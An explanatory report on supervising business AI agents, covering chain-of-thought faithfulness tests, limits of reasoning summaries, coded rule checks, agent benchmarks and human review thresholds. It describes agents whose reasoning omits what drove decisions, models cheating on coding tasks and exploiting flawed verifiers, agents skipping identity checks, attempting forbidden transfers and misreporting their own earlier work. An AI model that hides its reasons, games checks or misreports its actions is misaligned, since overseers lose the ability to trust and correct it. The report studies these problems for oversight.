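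Averaging also doesn't remove a scorer's consistent errors, such as accepting the agent's claim that it verified a customer. If a company uses the scorer during live runs, it can correct the error and the next run benefits at once, whereas an agent that has already learned from the faulty scores needs retraining.

The tasks were also more forgiving than most company work. The agents used public websites, and the researchers left out sites that block automated visitors. GPT-5 judged whether each run succeeded. Even the best agent failed more than half the time, and failure matters more when making a payment than when searching the web.

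## Whether an agent's written reasoning can be supervised at all

A judge that scores an agent's written reasoning assumes that the text reflects what led the model to its answer or action. If it doesn't, the judge can miss what drove the decision, as the monitor did in the Google DeepMind loan experiment even though it read every summary. Researchers test this assumption mainly by planting a hint and checking whether the reasoning mentions it, or by deleting a step and checking whether the answer changes.

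### Planting a hint

The best-known hint test is Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and graduate-level science, with hints pointing to one of the options. Some hints were answers suggested by a user, and others were in the question's metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so a long explanation is not evidence of a complete one.

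The refund agent could fail in the same way. A customer whose returns window has closed might say that a colleague already approved the refund, and the agent might pay it. If the agent's reasoning discusses only the broken kettle, it won't show a judge that the customer's remark changed the decision.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 of them. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 40% to 90% of those cases, depending on the model. Training method and model family predicted how often a model acknowledged hints better than its size did.

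These rates are too rough for small differences between models to mean much. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 13 percentage points apart. For hints in which a user suggests the answer, agreement between classifiers was as low as a kappa of 0.06, barely better than chance.

Because the experimenters planted the hint themselves, they know that reasoning which doesn't mention it has left out a cause of the answer. The rest of the reasoning may still be true, and these experiments don't measure how often models leave out causes in ordinary work. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked at standard benchmarks without planted hints and found misleading reasoning there too, though less of it in models that think at length before answering.

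### Deleting a step

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, asked 16 models to think step by step in their replies. They then removed one sentence at a time from each reply, showed the model the question again with the remaining sentences, and asked for an answer. On 486 medical exam questions, removing a sentence changed Claude Opus 4.6-R's answer only 1.7% of the time. Even when the model saw the question with just one of its sentences, it gave its original answer 89% of the time.

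In one case, a model diagnoses a man who fell ill two weeks after a heart procedure. It lists a mottled rash, kidney injury and a high count of one type of white blood cell, then concludes that cholesterol crystals are blocking small blood vessels. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting the blood-count step would almost never change such an answer, and they call reasoning like this decorative.

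But a step can be true and used even when it is unnecessary. A doctor who forgot the blood count might reach the same diagnosis from the rash and the kidneys. The model also sees the question again, so it can work out what the deleted sentence said. In the refund workflow, deleting "the kettle arrived on 3 March" would change nothing if the agent could still read the order record.

Basu and Chakraborty try to rule out redundancy with a bound. If a model has *k* separate lines of reasoning and each is enough to reach the answer, they argue, then

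$$\text{share of deletions that change the answer} \le \frac{1}{k}.$$

When GPT-5.4 judged whether film reviews were positive, deleting a step of its reasoning changed its answer 0.1% of the time. The paper concludes that the model would need at least 1,000 separate lines of reasoning, which is absurd, but this reverses the inequality. A share of 0.1% means there are at most 1,000 lines, so there could be only two. With two complete lines of reasoning, no single deletion would change the answer. The test therefore can't separate decorative steps from redundant ones.

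The high scores in the study are also doubtful. Deleting a step changed the answer of OpenAI's o4-mini for 88% of the film-review steps, which Basu and Chakraborty take as a sign of genuine reasoning. But when o4-mini was given the review and one of its own steps, it repeated its answer less than 2% of the time. With only two possible answers, a capable model should repeat its answer far more often, so the software may have counted missing or unreadable answers as changes. An earlier fault in the software that extracts answers had raised Claude's score on news topics from 3.5% to 73%. Such faults mostly inflate scores, so the 1.7% score is less doubtful.

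*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) runs a similar test on closed models in medicine, replacing each step with a placeholder. It counts replacements that turn a right answer wrong separately from those that turn a wrong answer right. Separate counts are more useful to a company because a step that affects the answer may make it worse.

Another approach is to change the facts and check whether the reasoning changes to match. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited medical questions, for example by changing "acute" mountain sickness to "chronic". After that edit, Llama 3.1 8B still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same drug. Across 11 open models, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the change in 73% of such edits.

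The unchanged answers are weak evidence of a fault, since two clinicians checked 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. Reasoning that repeats a fact no longer in the question is stronger evidence. The shop could easily run this test by changing the delivery date in a simulated order and checking which date the agent's reasoning uses.

### Harder questions

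Many of these tests use questions that a model can answer without writing anything first. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that this makes the written reasoning uninformative, because the model has already settled on an answer and writes only to justify it. When a task is too hard to do without written reasoning, the model has to work through it in the text.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found good evidence that a model can write as though undecided when its answer is already settled. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to predict the model's final answer partway through its reasoning. A second model tried to detect the answer from the text alone. If the probe succeeds much earlier than the second model, the answer was settled well before the text revealed it.

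As the reasoning went on, the rates at which the two predictions improved for DeepSeek-R1 differed by 0.417 on general-knowledge questions, which mostly need recall, but by only 0.012 on graduate-level science. For GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the difference was 0.435 on general knowledge and 0.227 on science. The reasoning was more informative on the hard questions for both models, though a clear gap remained for GPT-OSS.

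Difficulty doesn't guarantee that the text includes everything that matters. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave models thyroid cases that they could hardly ever diagnose correctly without reasoning first. For each fact about a patient, they compared how often the model was right with the fact in the prompt ($p_1$) and without it ($p_0$). The share of correct diagnoses that the fact influenced is then at least

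$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}.$$

If the model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, the fact influenced at least a fifth of the correct diagnoses. For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of its correct diagnoses, and a record that someone had queried the patient's use of a thyroid hormone influenced at least 24%. The model's written reasoning almost never gave either fact as a reason. Sex is relevant to diagnosing thyroid disease, so the model wasn't necessarily wrong to use it, but a reviewer reading the reasoning would not have known that it did.

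Bürger and colleagues explain that a model may need written reasoning for one part of a task, such as interpreting laboratory values, while another fact biases the result and never appears in the text. They expect the text to reveal a factor reliably only when the model needs many consecutive steps to work out that factor's effect. Their largest model had 31 billion parameters, and the behaviour they studied was harmless, so frontier models may differ.

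The evidence supports reading an agent's reasoning when the work is long and difficult. Bürger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which monitors that read the reasoning reliably caught frontier models cheating on coding tasks. The same may be true of an agent that diagnoses outages. But most refunds are easy, and comparing a delivery date with a returns window is the kind of task a model can finish before it writes anything.

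Training an agent to pass a check on its written reasoning can make the reasoning look better without changing the agent's behaviour. Other kinds of training may help, since *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training made models' reasoning more informative about what they went on to do.

### What a customer can read

In the hint and probe studies, researchers could read the models' full reasoning, but most business customers can't, because they use closed models. The table shows what developers receive through the main providers' APIs.

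| Models | By default | On request | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models | No reasoning text | Summary | Encrypted |
| OpenAI's hosted models | No reasoning text | Summary, on models that support it | Hidden or encrypted |
| Gemini 3 and 2.5 | No reasoning text | Summary, sometimes empty | Encrypted |
| Open-weight models | Usually the full reasoning | – | Readable |

*Thinking*, Anthropic's current developer guide, covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2. No setting returns the raw reasoning, but customers can get a summary written by a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models return this summary by default, while newer ones return an empty field unless the customer requests the summary. On several of the newest models, the API may refuse a request to include the internal reasoning in the reply.

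According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model in Anthropic's 2025 hint test, returned its full reasoning to customers, while Claude 4 models return a summary. A company that repeated the test on a current Claude model would therefore be testing the model and its summariser together.

According to OpenAI's current guide, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, reasoning tokens are not visible through the API. Customers can carry the reasoning over from one call to the next, but they can't read it. An earlier edition, *Reasoning models*, describes summaries of the reasoning that developers must request, and they may have to verify their organisation to receive them.

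Summaries can also be missing. A reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* describes this as known behaviour for the older o3 models, particularly when a request includes tools, which agents nearly always use. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which predates Gemini 4, also warns developers to expect empty summaries, for example after simple requests.

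A company can read everything an open-weight model writes, especially if it runs the model itself. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return the full reasoning of OpenAI's open models, which its hosted models don't offer. Companies that use someone else's servers often get the reasoning too. OpenRouter gives access to many models, and its guide *Reasoning Tokens* notes that most models and providers return their reasoning.

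### Labelling a summary

Anyone who labels a step from a summary is judging one model's account of another model's written reasoning, which may already omit what influenced the decision. Suppose the agent's reasoning mentions an improper influence in 60% of the cases where there is one, and the summary keeps the mention 90% of the time. Even a perfect judge would then catch only 54% of the cases. The 90% is a guess, and customers can't measure the actual rate because they don't have the original reasoning.

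Summaries are still useful as leads. If one contains the sentence "the customer is within the 60-day window" and the shop allows 30 days, a reviewer has found a probable misunderstanding and knows what to check. Such an error can justify opening the case. Marking a summary correct justifies much less, and the shop shouldn't release a payment on that basis, because the summary may be accurate about everything except the cause of the decision.

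Someone who reads only an agent's answers can miss information that appears in its reasoning. A keyword search of Young's runs found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts, compared with 28.6% of the answers that followed. Answers may leave things out simply because they are shorter, but they are often the only text a business customer reads.

### Supervising what the agent does

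Tool calls are much easier to supervise. The company's own software usually has to carry them out, so the provider can't hide them or replace them with a summary. A judge can see which tools the agent called, the arguments it passed (such as the customer number and the amount), and what changed in the company's systems. It can also check any evidence the agent cites against the source.

Here is how this would work for some errors in the refund workflow.

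| Error | What reveals it |
|---|---|
| The agent pays without verifying the customer | No identity check among the tool calls |
| It verifies one customer and pays another | Different customer numbers in the arguments |
| It pays £400 instead of £40 | The amount in the payment call |
| It cites 13 March as the delivery date, but the order says 3 March | The order record |
| It reports that it logged the refund, but nothing was saved | The state of the log |
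| It miscounts the days since delivery and pays too late a claim | Nothing, unless the judge repeats the calculation |
| It believes a customer who broke the kettle and blames the courier | Nothing in the shop's records |
| It is more generous to customers who write politely | Nothing in a single run |

The first five don't depend on the agent's honesty or on access to its reasoning, and fixed rules can catch several of them. But the judge must read records the tools produce, not a log the agent writes.

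The miscounted days show a weakness in the six-step procedure. The agent can check eligibility without calling a tool, so the most important judgement in the workflow may be recorded only in reasoning that the shop can't read. The shop can fix this by requiring the agent to give an eligibility tool the order number, the delivery date and the clause it relies on before it can pay. If the tool also calculates the deadline, the agent can't miscount, and a judge can compare the date and the clause with their sources. For less mechanical decisions, the shop can require the agent to cite the photograph or message that supports its conclusion.

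A citation shows that the evidence exists and supports the decision, but the agent may have decided for another reason and found the evidence afterwards. For many refunds, the agent's actual reason doesn't matter. If the customer is genuine, the kettle arrived broken and the claim was made in time, the shop owes the £40.

The reason matters more when the agent has discretion, for example over late claims. Each decision can then look defensible even if something unfair influenced it, and even a complete log of one run won't reveal that influence. The shop can test for it by running pairs of simulated requests that differ only in the customer's name or tone, much as Farquhar and colleagues changed applicants' nationality in the loan experiment. With 1,000 runs of each version, a gap between 90% and 86% approval would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The shop can run this test without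 access to the agent's reasoning, but it can only find influences that someone thinks to test.

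## A marketing agent and a customer database: checking steps against business rules

A company can test its agents' tool calls against its written business rules. Some rules are easy to check in code, such as one requiring an identity check before a payment. Others depend on what happened much earlier in the run, and an audit of a working marketing agent suggests that violations of these rules may not show up in outcome figures.

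### Four weeks of a marketing agent

In *LatentRiskBench*, Cong, He and colleagues (2026) audited the marketing assistant of an unnamed e-commerce company. The agent writes promotional copy, reads sales data and customer segments, prepares email campaigns and copies drafts to a marketing platform.

| Measure | Result over four weeks | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 0.92 | Legitimate tasks that the agent completed |
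| Outcome violations | 0.08 | Runs whose result broke a business rule |
| Residual risk | 0.61 | Runs whose last action would break a rule, given what came before, and which no safeguard stopped or corrected |
| State-reconstruction gain | 0.49 | Violations detected from the whole run, minus those detected from the last action alone, as a share of all violations |

The 0.61 may not mean that 61% of the agent's work broke the rules, because the denominator is unclear. The paper's formal definition divides by the number of risky runs, but its account of the audit seems to treat 0.61 as a share of all the final actions examined. The paper also doesn't report how many runs the audit covered. The margin of error would be about 14 points either way with 50 runs and about three with 1,000.

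The gap between 0.08 and 0.61 exists partly because residual risk concerns actions the agent proposes, while the outcome measure counts harm that has already happened. Cong and colleagues give the example of a campaign draft that contains restricted information but hasn't been sent. They don't report what happened to such drafts, so it's unclear whether the audit mostly found near misses, where staff removed the restricted information before sending, or breaches that the outcome check missed.

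GPT-4o-mini served as the LLM judge that assessed the runs. It receives the user's request, the agent's earlier actions and their results, the proposed last action, the business rules, and context such as approval records and sensitivity tags. From these it works out the facts that matter under the rules, including what information the draft contains, where it is going, who has approved it and whether the agent is still doing what the user asked. It then decides whether the action would break a rule and identifies the fact that makes it a violation. For example, copying a draft to an outside platform is routine, but it breaks a rule if the agent has earlier put internal pricing into the draft.

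Software then replays each flagged action in a sandbox and applies fixed rules to the event log to determine whether a violation occurs. Only confirmed violations count towards the 0.61. This guards against some false alarms, but the replay starts from the state the judge reconstructed, so an error in that state could go undetected. Replay also can't find violations the judge missed.

Two people independently labelled 148 items from the accompanying benchmark with a kappa of 0.90, and the judge agreed with them almost as well (0.88). The paper reports a false-alarm rate of 0.025 for the audit but no human labels for the live runs, so it is unclear how anyone established which live actions were harmless.

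The core of the benchmark is 100 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair end in the same action, which breaks a rule in one and is allowed in the other. When the judge saw only the last action, it flagged 9 of the 100 violations. When it also saw the earlier steps and context, it flagged 96 and passed 94% of the permitted versions. Cong and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap between 9 and 96 comes from the benchmark's design, because they chose cases whose last action looks harmless.

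Access to the earlier steps isn't enough to stop these violations. One safeguard that applied rules to the whole run without reconstructing the state left 92% of them in place. GuardAgent, the best safeguard tested, left 39%.

The audit cost an estimated $0.0028 per action and added a median of 0.43 seconds. At that rate, checking the payment in each of a thousand refunds would cost the shop $2.80. But Cong and colleagues ran the audit after the actions were complete, so their results don't show how well the judge would work as a live check.

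### Two rules for the refund

If the relevant facts are in structured records, ordinary code can replace the judge. A company turns each requirement in its written procedure into a test on the agent's steps. A test might check the order of steps, the agent's permissions or the evidence it needs before acting.

Here are two rules for the refund shop, written in the programming language Python:

```python
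# Run before each payment
def may_pay(payment, steps_so_far):
    return any(s.tool == "verify_identity" and s.succeeded
               and s.customer == payment.customer
               for s in steps_so_far)

# Run when the agent has finished
def refunds_logged(run):
    paid = {s.payment_id for s in run
            if s.tool == "pay_refund" and s.succeeded}
    logged = {s.payment_id for s in run
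              if s.tool == "log_refund" and s.succeeded}
    return paid <= logged   # every payment has a log entry
```

The first rule blocks any payment to a customer whose identity the agent hasn't verified. The second requires a log entry for every payment. Software can test the second rule only at the end of the workflow, because an agent that hasn't logged a payment yet may still log it.

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, make the same distinction. Their rule language uses temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. In that notation, the second rule is

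$$\mathsf{G}(\text{pay} \to \mathsf{F}\,\text{log}),$$

where **G** means "at every point in the run" and **F** means "eventually". A live check can enforce only those rules that the steps so far can definitely break. It leaves the others to an audit of the finished run.

Once the shop has written the rules, labelling another run takes almost no extra work. The first rule catches a fault that is common in tests. *One Step at a Time* (2026) reports that in a benchmark modelled on banks' identity checks, agents produced 31% to 49% of their correct answers without using any of the prescribed verification tools.

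However, the two rules have gaps. The agent could still open an order for an unverified person, so the shop should add the identity condition to the order lookup too. An agent that pays the same £40 twice and logs both payments would also pass.

Writing the rules takes the most work, and models can do some of it. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to turn 60 pages of the handbook of GitLab, a software company, and eleven articles of the GDPR, the European data protection law, into 290 rules with explicit conditions and decisions. Each rule had to quote its source word for word, which prevents the model from inventing a passage but doesn't show that it interpreted the passage correctly.

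A program then applied the rules to test requests for approval. Among the models that read the documents themselves, the best matched the program's decisions on 80% of single-stage requests. Some of the mismatches may come from errors in the coded rules, but a company that relies on agents to interpret its handbook should expect inconsistent decisions.

### Attempts that leave no trace

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) applies programmed checks to agents that work in customer relationship management (CRM) systems, where companies keep customer records. All three researchers work for Salesforce, which sells such systems. The benchmark has 555 tasks in nine business areas, with simulated customers and invented records.

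Each task has a contract, a set of conditions drawn from six kinds. A run succeeds only if it meets every condition in the task's contract.

| Kind of check | Example for a refund |
|---|---|
| Required actions | The identity check and the payment both succeeded |
| Arguments | The payment call has the right customer and amount |
| Order | The identity check came before the payment |
| Final state | The database shows one £40 refund |
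| Prohibitions | The agent made no forbidden call, used no other customer's details and changed no protected record |
| Reply | The agent told the customer when the money will arrive |

Programs make the first five kinds of check. An LLM judge assesses only the reply, and it can't overrule the programs.

The benchmark counts a forbidden attempt as a failure even if the system blocks it. In one task, a customer asks for a transfer from a frozen account, and the agent should explain why the transfer is impossible without attempting it. If the agent tries anyway, the system rejects the call and the final database is the same as if the agent had never tried, so the attempt can be detected only from the log of calls.

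A company should care about blocked attempts because the next system may not block them. Railway's API, for example, accepted the command that deleted PocketOS's database.

Conversely, a run can pass the checks on actions but leave a fault in the database. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly processed a $15.50 checkout and awarded 155 loyalty points. When the customer asked for more details, the agent wrongly claimed that it had made up its earlier results and ran the whole checkout again. The run passed the checks on required actions, their order and the reply. Only the final-state check found the fault, because the balance was 310 points instead of 155.

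The 16 systems completed between 64.3% and 83.6% of all tasks successfully. The table shows results for five of these systems, with separate figures for the 165 tasks whose contracts include a prohibition and the 390 whose contracts don't.

| System | All tasks | Tasks without prohibitions | Tasks with prohibitions | Obeyed the prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.6% | 88.2% | 72.7% | 92.1% |
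| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.0% | 84.6% | 75.8% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81.6% | 86.7% | 69.7% | 93.3% |
| Nemotron Super 3 120B | 65.6% | 68.2% | 59.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 64.3% | 70.3% | 50.3% | 84.8% |
| Average of all 16 | 77.6% | 82.1% | 66.8% | 91.2% |

On tasks with prohibitions, the agents failed about a third of the time but broke a prohibition in only about 9% of runs. In most failures, they didn't complete the permitted work properly. Nemotron Super obeyed the prohibitions most often, but it also made the fewest tool calls, so it may have broken fewer rules by doing less. A refund agent that refused every customer would never pay an impostor, so the shop needs to measure completed refunds as well as broken rules.

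Reading only the replies would have missed failures in 650 of the 6,432 runs in which the contract covered the reply. In each of these, the reply was satisfactory but the run failed another check. In 508 of them, the agent either didn't carry out a required action or did so too few times.

The leading systems are too close to rank with confidence, since eight of them are within three points of one another. Results also vary between runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 85.5% over three runs but succeeded all three times on only 78.2% of tasks.

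These scores measure how well agents meet the contracts, not whether the contracts are right. An agent would fail if it solved a problem in an acceptable way that the contract's author hadn't foreseen. Banerjee and colleagues confirmed that each task has at least one working solution, but they don't claim that independent experts reviewed all 555.

### Blocking and training with coded rules

A coded rule can block forbidden actions without blocking much legitimate work, which is difficult for LLM judges. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) compares the two on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures. The table gives the results for banking.

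| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 65% |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 58% | 100% |
| LLM judge checks each call | 42% | 100% |
| Coded rules | 70% | 100% |

Across the seven fields in the benchmark, the LLM judge blocked 98% of forbidden tasks, but agents completed only 24% of permitted ones. The comparison favours coded rules because SOPBench already supplies its procedures in structured form. A company would first have to convert its own written procedures into an equally precise form.

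The effect of blocking a call also depends on what happens next. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on artificial procedures. Blocking a call with a warning and letting the agent try again improved compliance for five of them. A stricter version, which ended the run after three violations of the same rule, produced the worst compliance of the three settings for four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's compliance score rose from 0.60 to 0.87 with warnings but fell to 0.53 under the stricter version. Ending a run can also do harm directly. If the shop stops its agent after the payment but before the log entry, the payment will be missing from the records.

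The same rules can provide a training reward. Elkoussy and Perez give each rule a weight and score a run by

$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{total weight of the broken rules}}{\text{total weight of all the rules}}.$$

If the shop gave its identity rule a weight of 3 and its logging rule a weight of 1, a run that broke only the identity rule would score 0.25, and one that broke only the logging rule would score 0.75. An agent can get partial credit for following some of the rules, and training discourages breaking the heavily weighted rules most.

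The model had 4 billion parameters and was trained on 300 short practice tasks. Half the reward depended on compliance, a quarter on the correct answer, and a quarter on similarity to a reference run.

| Test | Correct answers before and after | Compliance before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark (360 tasks) | 13.4% → 57.2% | 0.56 → 0.78 |
| New kinds of procedure (39) | 7.7% → 46.2% | 0.63 → 0.80 |
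| New tool names (39) | 23.1% → 61.5% | 0.65 → 0.77 |

The improvement on new procedures and tool names suggests that the model learned something general about following instructions in order. On the full benchmark, the model also cut its average number of tool calls from about 50 to 9. But the table only compares the trained model with the untrained one, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the compliance reward and how much from rewarding correct answers. The tools also did only simple arithmetic and, unlike real ones, never failed or gave ambiguous results.

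In *Beyond Outcome Verification*, Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026) use coded rules to check a model's written reasoning during training. They call the method verifiable process reward models and report that it makes the reasoning more coherent and better grounded in evidence. The method applies to reasoning with a fixed structure that a program can check, not to free-form thinking.

Coded rules avoid the inconsistency of an LLM judge, but a mistake in a rule affects every run where it applies. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduce such mistakes, for example by using outdated rules, and study how agents learn to exploit them in training.

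### What the rules miss

Some requirements call for judgement. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark of customer service in regulated industries, uses code to check the order of events and the agent's permissions, but needs an LLM judge for requirements about meaning, such as not misleading the customer. Using such a judge reintroduces the errors that AgentProcessBench measured.

Code can only partly check rules about evidence. Elkoussy and Perez tested a rule that every name, file path and number in an agent's answer must appear in the output of one of its tools. An agent that refuses to answer passes because it cites nothing. In their test, 21% of answers passed this rule, while 6% passed an LLM judge that looked for actual support.

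Written procedures also leave out exceptions that experienced staff make. Suppose the shop's employees accept a late return when the courier was slow to collect the parcel, but nobody has added this to the procedure. The coded rules would mark these refunds as wrong, and an agent trained on those labels would learn to refuse customers the shop wants to help.

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a way to find such gaps. Software compares past replies from human support staff with the available evidence and groups the claims that the evidence doesn't support. Some of these claims point to missing rules, but others may be staff mistakes, so someone still has to decide whether an unsupported reply reflects a sensible exception.

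The hardest faults to catch come from other software reacting to the agent's actions. Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *World of Workflows*, using a test version of ServiceNow, a system that large companies use to manage IT and other internal services. The test system has more than 4,000 business rules and 55 workflows (automated processes that start when certain records change).

In one example, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee. The employee's security clearance is high enough for both, so each assignment is allowed. But the first assignment leaves the employee with more than three items, which causes a hidden workflow to lower their clearance by one level. That change triggers another workflow, which looks for equipment the employee is no longer cleared to hold. The second assignment is now a violation, although the agent has seen only success messages.

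Gupta and colleagues gave four models 50 tasks with such traps. The models attempted each task twice, once with only the usual tool replies and once with a log of every database change.

| Model | Goal reached | Goal reached without a violation | Goal reached, with change log | Goal reached without a violation, with change log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
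| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the goal in 16 tasks when it saw only tool replies, but it broke a constraint in 14 of them. With the change log, it reached the goal without breaking a constraint in 15 tasks, up from 2, so missing information caused much of the problem. Every model still failed most tasks with the log, and the log roughly doubled Sonnet's cost per task. Gupta and colleagues add that many companies can't give agents such logs, because the logs are expensive and often require special access.

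All four models date from late 2025, and newer ones may anticipate side effects better. That wouldn't help a programmed checker that reads only the tool log, since the log doesn't contain the violation. Suppose the agent follows the procedure at every step, but a refund removes loyalty points, which lowers the customer's membership level and cancels free delivery on another order. Comparing the database before and after would reveal the change only if someone had thought to protect the delivery terms.

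### Putting the sequence in software

A company can avoid some of this checking by having ordinary software, instead of the agent, decide which step comes next. The model then handles the conversation.

Mui's *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable* describes how Salesforce adopted this design for its agent platform, Agentforce. In a test of an early refund agent, an engineer offered "my very valid and very verified email" as proof of identity, and the agent accepted it and prepared to pay. Salesforce's remedy was a fixed graph of tasks with gates between some of them, so the workflow can move on to the refund only after a verification function returns success. The model can still choose how to ask for an order number, because poor wording there does little harm.

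This is Salesforce's account of its own product, published in July 2026. It gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how often the design prevents failures or frustrates customers. The argument for the gate doesn't depend on those rates, though. If the payment function can't run without a successful verification, nothing a customer writes to the model will bypass the check. But the gate is only as reliable as the verification. If the verification only checks that an email address matches an order, an impostor who knows the address will pass.

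Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed already used fixed workflows, which also make errors easier to trace. The system in *One Step at a Time* gives the agent one instruction at a time and records each step's inputs and outputs, so a company can see which step went wrong. The agent has somewhat less autonomy as a result. If a customer asks for a replacement kettle halfway through a refund, someone must have already built a path for that request or a way to hand it to a person.

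A fixed sequence alone also wouldn't have prevented the marketing agent's violations. Copying a finished draft to the marketing platform was often the right step at the right time, but the draft contained information it shouldn't have. The company could add a gate that scans drafts for internal prices, but the scan might miss a sentence such as "we make almost nothing on this kettle", which reveals a margin without containing a number.

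## A clinical audit workflow: how much human review reliability takes

Companies rely on people to catch mistakes that both coded rules and automated judges miss. Reviewing every case would cancel much of the saving from using an agent, so a company needs a rule for choosing the cases most likely to be wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much review such rules require for 16 agent systems. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which sells data labelling and evaluation and so benefits if companies decide agents need careful testing.

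The agents audit patient records to answer questions such as whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. For that question, the agent has to work out the patient's normal level of creatinine (a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail), find out when the scan took place, and look for a rise in later blood tests. It answers yes, no, not enough data or medically ambiguous, and gives its confidence as a percentage. The 750 cases, 30 for each of 25 questions, come from the anonymised records of one large hospital.

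### Finding the cheapest review rule

The company first defines success. In the main analysis, a run succeeds if its verdict matches the reference verdict. The company can also require a sound process, for example that the agent didn't mistake the scan's order time for the time of the scan itself.

Next, the company looks for the cheapest review rule that meets a reliability target. The rules in this study use a confidence threshold, τ. Answers at or above the threshold go out unreviewed, and the rest go to a clinician. If $c(\tau)$ is the share of answers that go out unreviewed, $a(\tau)$ the share of those that are right, and $h$ the share of reviewed cases that end up right, the reliability of the agent and reviewers together is

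$$R(\tau) = c(\tau)\,a(\tau) + (1 - c(\tau))\,h.$$

With a target of *Y*, the company solves

$$\min_{\tau}\; k_{\text{agent}} + k_{\text{review}}\,(1 - c(\tau)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(\tau) \ge Y,$$

where $k_{\text{agent}}$ is the cost of running the agent on a case and $k_{\text{review}}$ the cost of a review. Suppose 70% of answers go out unreviewed and 84% of them are right, while reviewers get 90% of the rest right. Reliability is then 0.7 × 0.84 + 0.3 × 0.9, or about 86%.

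The company then freezes the rule and tests it on new cases. Chatrath and colleagues chose each rule on half of the 750 cases and tested it on the other half. A rule qualifies only if the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for its reliability reaches the target. Because a rule can do well on the first half partly by luck, they required each one to beat the target there by five percentage points. With this margin, 95% of the rules qualified across 31 targets, compared with 46% without it.

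### Similar accuracy, different amounts of review

On the first half of the cases, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. Clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's for the models to qualify at a target of 76%.

The gap arises because Sonnet 5's confidence better predicts whether it is right. In a hypothetical example, two agents each get 75 of 100 cases right, and the clinicians who review their answers are right 90% of the time. The first agent's 30 least confident answers contain 15 of its 25 errors. After clinicians review those 30, about three of them are still wrong, as are ten of the unreviewed answers, so 87 cases end up right. The second agent's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, so its 30 least confident answers contain only seven or eight errors, and about 80 cases end up right after review. Clinicians would need to review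 80 of that agent's answers to get 87 cases right.

Stated confidence predicted right answers with an AUROC of 0.68 for Sonnet 5 and 0.60 for GPT-5.4, where 0.5 is chance. If the hospital picked cases for review at random, it would need to review about 48% of each agent's cases to reach the required 81% on the first half. Using stated confidence to pick them reduced the share of cases reviewed by roughly 19 percentage points for Sonnet 5 and nine for GPT-5.4.

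Chatrath and colleagues chose this pair because the two systems were equally accurate but differed in the quality of their confidence, so the gap isn't typical of other pairs of systems. The two systems were equally accurate only on the first half. On the second half, the paper's figures imply that GPT-5.4 was right about 69% of the time and Sonnet 5 about 75%. That difference helps explain why Sonnet 5 was also more reliable after review (85.6% against 82.8%). It doesn't explain the thresholds, which came from the first half.

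The amount of review also depends on how finely graded an agent's confidence scores are, because a threshold can fall only between values the agent outputs. Qwen 3.7 Plus needed review of 61.9% of cases and MiniMax M3 only 33.9%, even though the two were equally accurate on the first half and Qwen's confidence scores better predicted which answers were correct. Qwen needed more review because its nearest available threshold gave far more reliability than the target required.

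The table shows how review grows with the target for six of the systems.

| System | 71% target | 76% target | 80% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.9% | 21.3% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.8% | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.0% | 29.6% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Did not qualify | 39.2% | 59.2% |
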